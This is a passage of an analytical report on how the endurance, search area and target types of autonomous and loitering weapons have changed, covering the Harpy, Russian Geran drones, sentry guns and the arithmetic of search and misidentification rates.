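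Weapons also differ in what they do when their energy runs out. The Harpy NG, a version that Israel Aerospace Industries showed in 2016, can attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it does not find its original target. The Drone 40's operator can disarm it remotely and land it for recovery. If a weapon that may attack on its own is set to go to a secondary target, it can also strike at the end of its endurance.

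### Boats and submarines

Endurance is less limited for boats than for aircraft because a boat needs no power to stay afloat. It can stop its engine and drift, using power only for its sensors and radio, and it can carry heavy fuel tanks without needing much more power to stay where it is. It can also save a lot of energy by going slowly, because the power needed to push a hull through the water rises steeply with speed.

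The Seagull's four-day endurance is therefore unremarkable for a 12-metre boat, although it is more than ten times that of any loitering munition in the table. People control the boat's gun from a station that can run two boats at once, so the Seagull cannot be counted as attacking autonomously for four days. The Chinese JARI is closer to being an autonomous weapon, since it can reportedly "undertake combat activities" by itself once it has received commands. It would take about 12 hours to cover its published range of 926 kilometres at top speed, and longer at a normal cruising speed. Kayser thought the JARI was too small and short-ranged for ocean missions on its own, and more likely to work from a larger crewed ship.

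Besides long-term power supply, Grand-Clément lists reliable autonomy on long missions and real-time communication, particularly under water, as separate challenges at sea. A boat with fuel for three months still has to run that long without a mechanic. Poor communication makes remote control harder, which is an argument for letting an undersea weapon act alone, but it also means that nobody can call off an attack if circumstances change.

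Newer vessels are much larger than the Seagull. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, christened the Defiant, a 55-metre ship designed never to carry a crew. A month later Australia announced that it would buy a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large uncrewed submarines for surveillance and strikes. In the air, the Airbus subsidiary AALTO reported in 2025 that its Zephyr, an unarmed solar-powered aircraft, had stayed up for 67 days. All three suggest that machines can work for longer without people on board. A navy would still have to decide whether to let a Defiant or a Ghost Shark attack without approval, and for how long.

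### The Harpy and the trend

Newer loitering munitions in the table mostly do not outlast older ones. The Harpy can operate at least as long as every later munition listed. The Mini Harpy, which the same company unveiled 33 years after the Harpy, lasts less than a quarter as long.

Gettinger's database covers about 220 designs from 1972 to early 2023. Among those with a listed endurance, the median is between four and five hours for the dozen designs from before 2000 and about 36 minutes for the roughly 70 from 2020 onwards. Some rows are incomplete or hard to read, so both medians are approximate, but these flaws could not explain such a large fall.

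The typical design now has a shorter endurance because it is much smaller. The lightest of the dozen older designs weighed about 20 kilograms, while many of the new ones weigh less than 10 and a few less than one. The lighter designs were meant for infantry, who previously had no loitering munition. Their half-hour endurance lowers the median, but it is an increase for a platoon that had no such weapon before.

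The longest endurance has hardly increased. Stream C, an Estonian design from 2019, has a listed endurance of 10 hours, one more than the Harpy's, and the Shadow-50, which a company in the United Arab Emirates unveiled in 2021, has nine. Endurance has not obviously improved among aircraft of similar weight either. The American E-45 of 1972 weighed 20.5 kilograms and could reportedly fly for five hours with a 6.8-kilogram payload. The Israeli Hero-250 of 2015 weighs 25 kilograms and flies for one hour with a 5-kilogram payload. The two designs have different purposes, so the comparison doesn't show that engineers have become worse at building small aircraft. They have probably put their advances into other things, such as cameras and launchers that a small unit can carry.

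The case against growth has a weakness, however, because the Harpy's nine-hour figure comes from its maker's current product page, which Watts and Bode consulted decades after the weapon's development began. They report that the company has improved the Harpy's range over the years, and that the redesigned airframe of the Harpy NG increased its endurance. Yet Gettinger lists both the original and the NG at nine hours. One of these statements must be imprecise, and the Harpy of the 1980s quite possibly could not fly for nine hours. If it could fly for only four, this weapon's maximum endurance has more than doubled.

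This probably wouldn't support a general claim that endurance has grown, because other old designs also have long listed endurances. Boeing's Pave Tiger, a 1983 design, is listed at eight hours, and several others from the 1970s are listed at five or six. These figures are also claims, and some of the designs may never have achieved them. But the newer figures are no better documented, so there's little reason to discount only the old ones.

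An army may still get more total hours of loitering from small munitions than from large ones. Ten munitions that can fly for nine hours provide 90 hours between them, and 500 that can fly for half an hour provide 250. Much of the growth in endurance has been in this combined total, as munitions have become cheaper and more numerous. The extra hours add to autonomous operation only if the munitions are allowed to attack without human approval, and most makers of small munitions deny that theirs are.

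### Whether mines count

Naval mines could operate for long periods well before anyone built a loitering munition. A moored contact mine needs no power to wait for a ship to hit it. A mine that listens for ships needs only enough power to run its sensors, so its stored energy lasts months or even years. Corrosion or a built-in timer may end the mine's working life before its energy runs out.

A mine attacks without human approval, and usually nobody is in contact with it. Its endurance, its waiting time, its time out of contact and the time in which it may attack on its own are therefore practically the same. By the strictest of these measures, a mine lasts far longer than any aircraft or boat in the table.

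As early as 1907, states in effect limited how long a weapon may operate autonomously, a figure that modern specification sheets omit. The Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines, concluded that year, prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

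The longest period of autonomous operation has therefore not grown for generations under the ICRC's definition, which includes mines. The American definition excludes mines, so the longest period under it is a matter of hours, which weapons like the Harpy reached decades ago.

Excluding mines is defensible, because a mine stays in place and threatens only the water around it, while a loitering munition searches for targets. The distinction is less clear for mines such as the US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service around 1980. It waited in deep water and, when it detected a submarine, released a torpedo that homed in on the target. Weapons that can wait for a long time and then pursue a target have therefore existed for more than 40 years, though only under water.

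Drones may now be gaining a similar ability to wait for targets. Grand-Clément describes research on drones that can perch on a wider range of surfaces, which would let them keep watch for long periods while using little or no power. In Ukraine, crews on both sides have landed small piloted drones beside roads to wait for vehicles, though a person still flies the drone and picks the vehicle. If a munition could land, wait for days and then take off to attack anything that matched its target profile, it could lie in wait like a mine and still fly to its target. Aircraft could then operate autonomously for much longer, but a brochure that listed only flight time would still give the munition's endurance as half an hour.

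## How large an area they can cover

Kayser said that the "geographical area of operation" had grown. This may mean the reachable area, which depends on the weapon's range, or the search area. "Search area" can mean either the searched area, which is the ground or water that the sensors cover while the weapon looks for a target, or the permitted area, where the weapon's settings allow it to attack. A weapon may be allowed to attack anywhere in a large district but have only enough energy to search a small part of it.

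Manufacturers publish a weapon's range, which gives the reachable area, but they rarely publish anything about the other two areas. A one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres can reach any point in a circle of 3.1 million square kilometres, but it searches none of that circle if it flies to fixed coordinates. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that even military systems advertised as navigating autonomously mostly followed coordinates entered by an operator. A few newer systems could plan their own route, though people still set the speed, altitude and objective.

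### How much a Mini Harpy can search

According to its maker, the Mini Harpy can search for targets and attack them without a person's approval, so all three areas matter for it. It has a range of 100 kilometres, so it can reach any point in a circle of about 31,400 square kilometres (π × 100²), slightly more than the area of Belgium.

The area the munition can search is the width of the strip its sensors cover, multiplied by its speed and its searching time. Kayser gives a loitering speed of 55 to 85 knots, and the defence publisher Janes put the endurance at two hours. At 55 knots, or about 100 kilometres an hour, and with an assumed strip width of 1 kilometre, the munition searches 1 × 100 × 2 = 200 square kilometres, which is less than 1 per cent of the circle it can reach.

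Search theory can turn this figure into a chance of finding something. The theory began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which was looking for efficient ways to detect enemy submarines in the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). Rescue services later adopted it, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives its simplest formula. Suppose that one target sits still somewhere in a zone, with every spot equally likely, and that the searcher wanders over the zone at random. Divide the searcher's path into many short pieces. Each piece covers a small fraction of the zone, so the chance of missing the target on that piece is one minus that fraction. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of missing the target on the whole path, and subtracting the result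 from one gives the chance of finding it:

P = 1 − e^(−WVT/A)

Here W is the width of the strip, V the speed, T the searching time, A the area of the zone, and e the constant 2.718. If the zone measures 1,000 square kilometres, the Mini Harpy's 200 square kilometres of searching gives P = 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. Searching in parallel strips that never overlap would raise this only to 20 per cent. The difference is larger when there is enough searching to cover the whole zone once. Parallel strips would then find the target every time, while a random search would find it only 63 per cent of the time.

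The result depends heavily on which endurance figure is right. *Mini Harpy* (2025), a brochure by the manufacturer, IAI, lists one hour, while IAI's product page gives "at least 80 minutes". The munition also uses part of that time flying to the zone. The table shows the area searched and the chance of finding the target in a zone of 1,000 square kilometres, assuming the munition flies at a constant 100 kilometres an hour.

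| Endurance | Zone begins at the launcher | Zone begins 50 km away | Zone begins 100 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 200 km², 18% | 150 km², 14% | 100 km², 10% |
| 80 minutes | 133 km², 12% | 83 km², 8% | 33 km², 3% |
| 1 hour | 100 km², 10% | 50 km², 5% | None |

Based on the brochure's figure, a Mini Harpy that flies slowly to the edge of its range has no time left to search. It could fly there faster, at up to 200 knots, but that would drain the battery sooner.

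Doubling the assumed width of the strip to 2 kilometres increases the area searched as much as doubling the time in the air, and it needs no larger battery. The Coast Guard notes that the width depends on the sensor, the object and the surroundings, and that it shrinks in haze and over rough, forested ground. It also distinguishes detecting an object from recognising it. If a camera can pick up a vehicle 2 kilometres away, but the software can tell a tank from a lorry only at 500 metres, the useful strip is 1 kilometre wide, with 500 metres on each side. A transmitting radar is much easier to find because its signal carries a long way. If the munition could detect the signal across a strip 20 kilometres wide, it would cover 4,000 square kilometres in two hours. But if the crew switched the radar off while the munition passed, the munition's anti-radar sensor would detect nothing.

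This makes it hard to say whether the areas searched have grown. The Harpy NG, an upgrade of the Harpy, can loiter for nine hours according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, and at the same speed and width it would search 900 square kilometres. The newer Mini Harpy searches less ground, but its camera lets it look for targets that emit no signal, which the original Harpy could not do.

### Where a weapon may attack

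People set the permitted area before launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the procedure for two missiles that can select targets: the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, which attacks armoured vehicles, and the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, which attacks ships. The operator gives the missile an area and a type of target instead of one particular target. The operator must first assess whether the missile might hit friendly forces, civilians or civilian objects in that area, and program it accordingly. The operator can also set an altitude and a minimum flight time. The Harpy similarly flies to its area along a programmed route and switches on its radar seeker only when it arrives, so it ignores any radar it passes on the way.

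If the permitted area is much larger than the area the weapon searches, nobody knows in advance which part it will search. In the example above, the commander has to consider everyone in 1,000 square kilometres, although the munition will pass over at most a fifth of that area. Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions can now operate over larger areas and for longer, which makes it harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. They want states to limit both the area and the duration.

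A smaller permitted area also makes the search more effective. If the commander can narrow the zone to 100 square kilometres, the same two hours of flight give an 86 per cent chance of finding a target that is there, and people have a tenth as much ground to check for civilians. But narrowing the zone takes better intelligence, and poor intelligence is one reason to send a weapon that can search. An army that knows only that a radar is somewhere in a district can send many munitions, accept a low chance of success or wait until it knows more.

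### What has widened the area

Satellite navigation lets a cheap drone find its way over long distances, but the signals are weak and easy to jam. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen called this dependence on GPS a key vulnerability and reported strong interest in alternatives. One of these is inertial navigation, in which the drone calculates its position from its own movements since launch, without any outside signal. However, small measurement errors accumulate during the flight, so the drone can end up far from its calculated position (Defence24, *Geran-4 drone upgraded. Chinese engine removed*).

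A camera can correct these errors by comparing the ground below with stored images of the route. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching terrain and images against stored data in the 1980s, and Russia now uses the technique on drones that it builds in large numbers. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs* describes the findings of GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, on a version of the Geran-4 that Russia began using in autumn 2026. This version matches images from launch to target and also carries a magnetic sensor that reduces the drift of its inertial system. It can therefore cross areas where jamming would have sent earlier versions off course. The stored images only help the drone find its position, so a person still has to set its destination.

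Satellite communication also widens the area a weapon can cover. Ordinary radio links usually need a clear line of sight, which limits the Israeli Seagull boat to about 100 kilometres from its operators. Kayser reports that the boat can also use a satellite link, which lets people control it from much farther away and so removes one of the reasons for making it autonomous.

Without a satellite link, a weapon can travel beyond the range of its operator's communications. The Australian Drone 40 has a range of 20 kilometres but can send data over only 10, so an operator who stays at the launch point has no contact with it in three quarters of the area it can reach. If a person must confirm every target, as its maker says, the operator has to move forward or relay the signal to use the drone in that outer area. The Chinese Blowfish helicopter drone, by contrast, has a range of 25 kilometres and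 a video link that works over 30.

A larger vehicle, ship or aircraft can also carry a weapon part of the way. The Mini Harpy comes in a sealed canister that fits on a ground vehicle or a ship, and a mother ship can control China's JARI boat. A carrier adds its own range to the weapon's and can also increase the area the weapon searches. A Mini Harpy, which can fly for two hours, can search twice as much ground when released at the edge of its search zone as when it must first fly 100 kilometres to get there. Ukrainian intelligence has said Russia may launch its Geran-5 drones from Su-25 attack aircraft.

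### Sea, air and land

The air and the sea contain few obstacles. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that an aircraft or boat could in theory navigate by itself for long periods by following coordinates and avoiding collisions. A ground vehicle has to deal with ditches, walls, mud, rubble, and people and other vehicles whose behaviour it cannot predict. In 2017 most ground vehicles that could navigate alone relied on detailed maps made in advance, which restricted them to familiar places such as the perimeter of a base. Of the 381 systems in the SIPRI dataset, 221 operated in the air, 90 on the ground and 68 at sea.

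Targets are also easier to pick out at sea and in the air, where there is little around a ship or aircraft that software could mistake for it. Kayser notes that autonomous targeting therefore started mainly in these environments, except for the landmine, which caused well-known humanitarian problems. In 2021 he found that ground vehicles had worked with mixed success and still needed a person to steer them remotely. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were using ground robots, largely to carry supplies, and people still drove most of them.

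Loitering munitions can navigate simply because they fly, but they still have to recognize targets on land, which is hard. This helps to explain how the area over which weapons can hunt for targets on land expanded while ground robots made slow progress. A munition's range therefore doesn't show how well it can recognize targets once it arrives. Kayser thought the abundance of civilians and civilian objects on land was one reason why many loitering munitions reportedly needed an operator to approve the strike.

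Land weapons that can act alone have mostly stayed in one place. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. Because it can turn in a full circle, it can watch about 28 square kilometres by day and 15 at night, if nothing blocks its view. A Mini Harpy can search a much larger area but may pass over each spot only once, while the gun can keep scanning the same area for as long as it has power. The gun's maker told the BBC that all its customers had set the weapon to require a person's approval before firing.

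### Russia's Geran drones

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone with a propeller and a triangular wing. Its first documented use in Ukraine was in September 2022, according to *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar 2026), a CSIS paper written with Nicole Errera. Bondar argues that the Geran's distinguishing feature is how quickly Russia changes it, with improvised modifications going from combat trial to mass production in weeks.

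The early Gerans flew to preset coordinates and did not search for targets. Centrum.cz's *Rusko nasadilo kamikadze drony s AI, které si samy najdou cíl*, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that later versions still fly most of the way by satellite and inertial navigation. Their software processes camera images only in the last seconds, to recognise the target and adjust the point of impact. The Czech headline, which means "Russia has deployed AI kamikaze drones that find their own target", suggests more autonomy than the article describes.

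| Date | Drone | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Geran-2 | First documented use in Ukraine, against preset coordinates |
| June 2025 | Geran-2, version MS001 | Ukrainian intelligence reports a camera and an image-processing computer in the wreckage |
| January 2026 | Geran-5 | First use of a larger, jet-powered type |
| May 2026 | Geran-4 | Ukrainian intelligence presents a smaller jet-powered type |
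| June 2026 | Geran-2 "Seeker" | Russia's defence ministry uses this name when it announces a strike in Kharkiv |
| Autumn 2026 | Geran-4, new version | Image matching along the route |
| November 2026 | Geran-5, new version | Ukrainian intelligence reports speeds of up to 1,000 km/h |

The comparison in NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026) is apt, because Russia is making its drones faster and harder to jam, as designers of cruise missiles did before. It has not obviously increased their range. Antena 3's *Rusia și-a modernizat dronele Geran-4 cu un sistem de navigație îmbunătățit*, a Romanian report, gives a range of about 770 kilometres for the Geran-4 and 950 for the Geran-5, while the Samad-3 drones that Houthi forces used in 2019 probably flew over 1,200. These jet-powered types are also rare, with Centrum.cz citing an estimate of 30 to 80 launches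 a month, out of thousands of drones.

The evidence for onboard target seeking is uneven. The camera and computer in the 2025 wreckage show that the Geran-2 could process images, but the software of the two jet types is less well documented, according to Centrum.cz. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in an article republished by Salon that some Gerans can guide themselves in the final phase after a person has selected the target. A Geran that works this way has terminal guidance and is not an autonomous weapon.

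McAuliffe also describes a harder case, in which Russia used a different AI-equipped drone against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. People had chosen the petrol station as the target area, and the software picked the exact point to hit within it. If a drone with the Geran-5's range looked for its target only within 500 metres of a point that someone had chosen, it would search about 0.8 square kilometres of the 2.8 million it could reach.

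McAuliffe reports that another Russian drone, the V2U, is set up to select and attack targets without an operator after launch, and that examples recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need. Human approval during the flight is therefore unlikely, but wreckage cannot show how large an area the crew had allowed the drone to search.

### Ukrainian long-range drones and the risk of error

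Ukraine has made the boldest claim for a drone that flies without a radio connection to a pilot and chooses its own target. McAuliffe reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used such a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea. Fedorov gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Nobody outside the programme has publicly confirmed what the software did.

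Ukrainian companies describe more limited uses. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of specialists by the Kyiv news agency UNN, the chief executive of the drone and missile maker Fire Point, Irina Terekh, said that her company compares camera images with a map to make a final correction, and that a human should still make the final decision. Another specialist told UNN that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukraine's drone forces publish. He added that a drone can carry images of tanks and other vehicles and look for a match by itself. The two accounts are compatible if most of these drones search only briefly, near a place a person has picked.

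One specialist in the survey objected to sending a drone much farther on its own. If it has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, he said, "a system error may occur along the way", and it could then endanger friendly forces or civilians. He preferred that an operator guide the drone to the target area and that it search only from there.

He did not say what kind of error he had in mind. He may have meant navigation errors, which build up with distance. A drone that flies 200 kilometres with its heading wrong by one degree ends up about 3.5 kilometres to the side. It can then miss its target, but a drone that is allowed to choose its own target can also attack outside the permitted area, because it uses its estimated position to work out where that area is. Suppose the commander has drawn a square of 10 by 10 kilometres after confirming that it contains no civilians. If the drone is 3.5 kilometres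 east of its estimated position, the square in which it will attack is also shifted 3.5 kilometres east, and 35 of its 100 square kilometres are ground that no one checked.

Image matching is a good answer to this part of the objection, because each successful match removes most of the error built up since the last one, so the total no longer keeps growing with distance. Faster drones also help, since some inertial errors grow with time. A 900-kilometre flight takes five hours at 180 kilometres an hour, but an hour and a half at 600, the Geran-5's upper cruising speed. However, matching may fail over water, under low cloud or where snow or shelling has changed the ground, and a false match could give the drone a wrong position that its navigation system treats as accurate.

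Better navigation does not correct faults in the recognition software or account for changes on the ground during the flight. A drone may reach the right square an hour after friendly troops have moved into it. The specialist's preferred arrangement, in which an operator guides the drone to the area, reduces this risk because the operator can look at the ground just before the search begins. However, it requires a working link for most of the flight, and jamming can cut that link.

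## Which targets they can be set to attack

A weapon's target profile determines what it attacks once it has reached the right area. Kayser's claim that the types of target have grown is therefore a claim about profiles, and a profile is always a stand-in for what a commander wants to hit. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, illustrates this with landmines. An anti-personnel mine may explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, including soldiers, children and many animals. The threshold for an anti-vehicle mine may be 150 kilograms, which both tanks and tractors exceed.

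Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then miss some real targets. A weapon that attacks only objects with the full outline of one model of tank will miss that tank when it is half hidden behind a wall. A broader profile catches more of the tanks, but also more objects that are not tanks. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may intend it for armoured vehicles, but civilian cars also fit the profile, and the commander has to know this to judge the likely harm.

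### What it means to identify a target

Makers often advertise that a weapon "identifies" targets, a word that covers several abilities. Detection establishes only that something is there. In 2017 the sensor on the ScanEagle, an American surveillance drone, could distinguish objects on the sea from the water around them but not from one another. Recognition assigns the object to a type. Norway's Naval Strike Missile, for example, determines a ship's class by comparing an infrared image of it with stored models. Identification picks out the individual, such as one frigate among several of the same class. Some air-defence systems send a radio query to find out whether an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, because, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note, the method can positively identify only friends.

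Software can detect and recognise objects and sometimes help to identify them, but whether an object may lawfully be attacked is a separate question. Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from those that become military objectives through their use, location or purpose, such as a hotel that temporarily houses troops. A camera can show that a building is a hotel, but not whether the troops left yesterday. Those who plan an attack must also do what they feasibly can to verify the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what that duty requires when a weapon selects the target.

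People can get this judgement wrong even when the machine's data are right. In July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes showed that an approaching Iranian airliner was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending fighter and shot it down.

Armed forces supply some of the missing context in advance. Air-defence crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their systems and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. They may also restrict the list of targets. The ship-mounted Phalanx gun can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, but its land version, the Centurion, attacks only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

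### From radars to buildings

The table gives a dated example for each kind of target. Most of the examples come from Boulanin and Verbruggen.

| Target | What the profile measures | Example | Did a person approve the individual target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio signal | Harpy loitering munition, Israel, 1986 | No, by its maker's account |
| Ship | Radar echo or infrared image | Anti-ship Tomahawk missile, United States, 1980s | No; people set the area and the type of target |
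| Submarine | Sound | CAPTOR mine, United States, around 1980 | No |
| Incoming rocket or missile | Speed and course | Drozd protection system for tanks, Soviet Union, 1978 | No |
| Aircraft | Speed, course and radio replies | Aegis on the USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes |
| Armoured vehicle | Radar image | Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, Britain, operational by 2017 | No, unless the crew guides it with a laser |
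| Person | Heat and movement | SGR-A1 sentry gun, South Korea, 2006 | Yes |
| Drone | Camera image | Sentry drones from a Ukrainian company, 2025 | Only a plan, for launch without a pilot |
| Building or installation | Camera image | Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the petrol station, but not the exact point |

The list is ordered roughly by how clearly targets stand out from their surroundings, starting with the clearest, rather than by date. By the end of the 1980s, weapons could already attack radars, ships, submarines and missiles without human approval. The first automatic air-defence system, the American Mark 56, dates from the Second World War, and at least 89 countries had such systems by 2017. The newer targets are mostly on land, and people have usually kept the final decision to attack them.

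Radars are convenient targets because their transmissions reveal them and few civilian objects send out similar signals. The Harpy NG has a wider target profile than the original Harpy because it can detect more radar frequencies. According to a description that Watts and Bode cite, the Mini Harpy can attack fully autonomously when it homes in on a radar, but it needs a person's guidance when it uses its camera against something that does not transmit.

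Operators of the Naval Strike Missile build its target library by turning photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models. Kongsberg, which makes and sells the missile, claims that the probability of attacking a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero. The ICRC also considers a merchant ship unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine.

An air-defence gun doesn't need an image of its target. The Phalanx checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile. Systems that protect tanks work similarly. All 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen found can detect a target and fire at it without human approval, because a rocket arrives before anyone could approve the shot. Crews are more cautious with aircraft,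 which may carry passengers. On Aegis ships, they reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against cruise missiles.

Armoured vehicles are harder to identify because there are many other objects on the ground. The Brimstone missile reportedly uses detailed radar images to rule out buses, cars and buildings as targets. The United States worked on a loitering weapon called LOCAAS from 1990 but cancelled it in 2007, reportedly in part because it was to operate fully autonomously.

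People were among the first targets of autonomous weapons, if mines count. A newer example is the sentry gun, a gun turret that guards a border or a base. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other weapons that used recognition software on people. The software detected heat and movement but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. The SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech of 2007 only alerted an operator, who could question the person over a loudspeaker before deciding whether to fire. South Korea's Super aEgis II of 2010 was originally designed to be able to carry out every step without an operator. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so its maker added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun. All its customers reportedly chose that mode.

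The maker was also working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. Even if that worked, the gun would still be matching a pattern. The host of Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels* says that a machine does not genuinely recognise a human being as a person. This objection is partly ethical. The ICRC, which has both ethical and legal objections, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

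Drones have become targets because there are so many of them. The March 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a plan by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law for drones that would sit in front of a trench, scan the sky and take off by themselves to ram attackers. These drones were the last of the plan's five stages, and the company had only the first stage in production.

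A weapon rarely needs to search for a building, because the building doesn't move and an army can enter its coordinates. Recognition is still useful for choosing a point to hit. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators think the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike most likely picked out propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise.

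Watts and Bode's catalogue of 24 loitering munitions lists three as anti-radiation weapons, which attack radars (the Harpy, the Harop and the Chien Hsiang), eight as anti-armour and 13 as anti-personnel. These labels give a munition's intended target but don't show whether its software can find that target. An anti-personnel munition, for example, may carry only a camera through which an operator looks for people. The clearest claims of attack without approval concern the anti-radiation weapons, the smallest group. Kayser's account is therefore well supported on the range of things that software can pick out, but less so on the range of things that weapons attack by themselves.

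### From stored signatures to learned images

Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, and for decades fielded weapons relied on stored signatures. Engineers decided which features mattered, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine, and put them in a library. The software measured the same features in the sensor data and checked whether they matched the library. An expert could read the library and know roughly what would trigger the weapon. But a tank looks different from every side, in snow or under a tree, and nobody could store a signature for every case.

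Learned recognition starts from examples instead. Developers collect thousands of images, label each one "tank", "lorry" or "person", and let a program adjust a large set of internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. When the program receives a new image, it calculates a score for each label. People set the minimum score that counts as a match. If they lower it, the software finds more real targets but also accepts more lookalikes.

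The target profile then consists of all the images that would score highly enough, and no one can write those out in advance as they could a list of features. Boulanin and Verbruggen worried about how such software would react to input very unlike its training images. If every lorry in the training set stood on a dry road, nobody can be sure what score a lorry in a flooded field will get. The ICRC argues that a weapon is unlawful if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, because using it amounts to firing blind. Developers can reply that they can test learned software on thousands of new images and measure its errors, and that a commander may learn more from those measurements than from a readable list. But the measurements only help if the test images resemble the place where the weapon will be used.

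Learned profiles can also be extended quickly. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises aircraft, missiles and drones by their sound, though it only warns air-defence crews. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to gather enough recordings, and they then update all the sensors remotely. A weapon with learned recognition could gain a new kind of target in much the same way, without any visible change to the weapon.

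### How far away the software can recognise a target

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen called target recognition in existing weapons "rather rudimentary". It worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Developers lacked training images, partly because armed forces kept them secret, and recognition based on machine learning was still confined to research because it was hard to predict. Boulanin and Verbruggen blamed these problems rather than the sensors.

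According to a CSIS study, the range at which drones in combat in Ukraine can recognise targets rose from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian module the size of a bar of soap, fits many types of drone. Its developer trained it on publicly available data to recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery, air-defence systems and tanks, and says that it locks on from 1 kilometre away. CSIS says people still made the decision to attack. In Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, a Greek news report from 2026, the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar says that Russian systems use images to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

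With the same camera, a tank at 1 kilometre covers only about one eleventh as many pixels as it does at 300 metres, which makes it harder to recognise. The longer range gives an operator more time to check the target, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover 1 kilometre, compared with 11 seconds for 300 metres. It also lets the drone start its terminal guidance before it comes within range of a jammer near the target.

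The figures are weak evidence of how fast the technology has improved. They come from a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, not on independent tests, so they belong in the claimed grade. CSIS does not date the 300 metres, and Boulanin and Verbruggen gave no comparable distance for drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the distances from CSIS's study in April 2026 and reported no new measurement. A kilometre is not a record either, since the Super aEgis II gun turret could supposedly detect a person at 3 kilometres by day in 2010. But a gun turret can carry a much larger camera than a small drone, and detecting a warm, moving shape is easier than recognising what it is.

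Above all, distance does not show how often the software is wrong. A useful test would count the real targets the software missed and the harmless objects it accepted as targets. It would use images the developers had never seen, taken in fog and rain and among buildings, where CSIS reports that recognition is still difficult.

### Why accurate software can still pick many wrong targets

Even a low error rate can lead to many wrong attacks if harmless objects far outnumber real targets. Suppose a district of 1,000 square kilometres contains 10 enemy trucks and 500 civilian lorries that look somewhat like them. If the software recognises 80 per cent of the enemy trucks and misidentifies 1 per cent of the lorries as enemy trucks, it will pick out 8 trucks and 5 lorries. If munitions attack everything it picks out, 5 of the 13 attacks, or 38 per cent, will hit civilian lorries.

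In general, the share of wrong attacks is

Lf / (Lf + Tr)

where L is the number of lookalikes, f the fraction of them that the software mistakes for targets, T the number of real targets and r the fraction of those that it recognises. The next table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| Case | Trucks attacked | Lorries attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 5 | 38% |
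| Software recognises every truck | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Software mistakes 0.1% of lorries instead of 1% | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 50 lorries instead of 500 | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 truck left instead of 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 86% |

Better recognition of real trucks hardly reduces the share of wrong attacks, while fewer false matches or fewer lorries reduce it a great deal. This is one reason autonomous weapons have done better at sea and in the air, where lookalikes are scarce. The last row is the most worrying because the weapon is unchanged and the enemy has only driven most of its trucks away, perhaps between the last reconnaissance flight and the attack. A maker therefore cannot quote a fixed share of wrong attacks, because it depends on where and when an army uses the weapon.

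The example assumes the software checks each vehicle once. If it checked ten times and its errors were independent, the chance of misidentifying a given lorry at least once would rise from 1 per cent to almost 10, so about 48 lorries would match at some point. Real errors are not independent, since software that misidentifies a lorry once will probably do so again from the same angle, and designers can require several matches in a row before an attack. But a weapon that waits over an area for longer still has more chances to make a mistake.

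### A surrendering soldier, a civilian truck and a decoy

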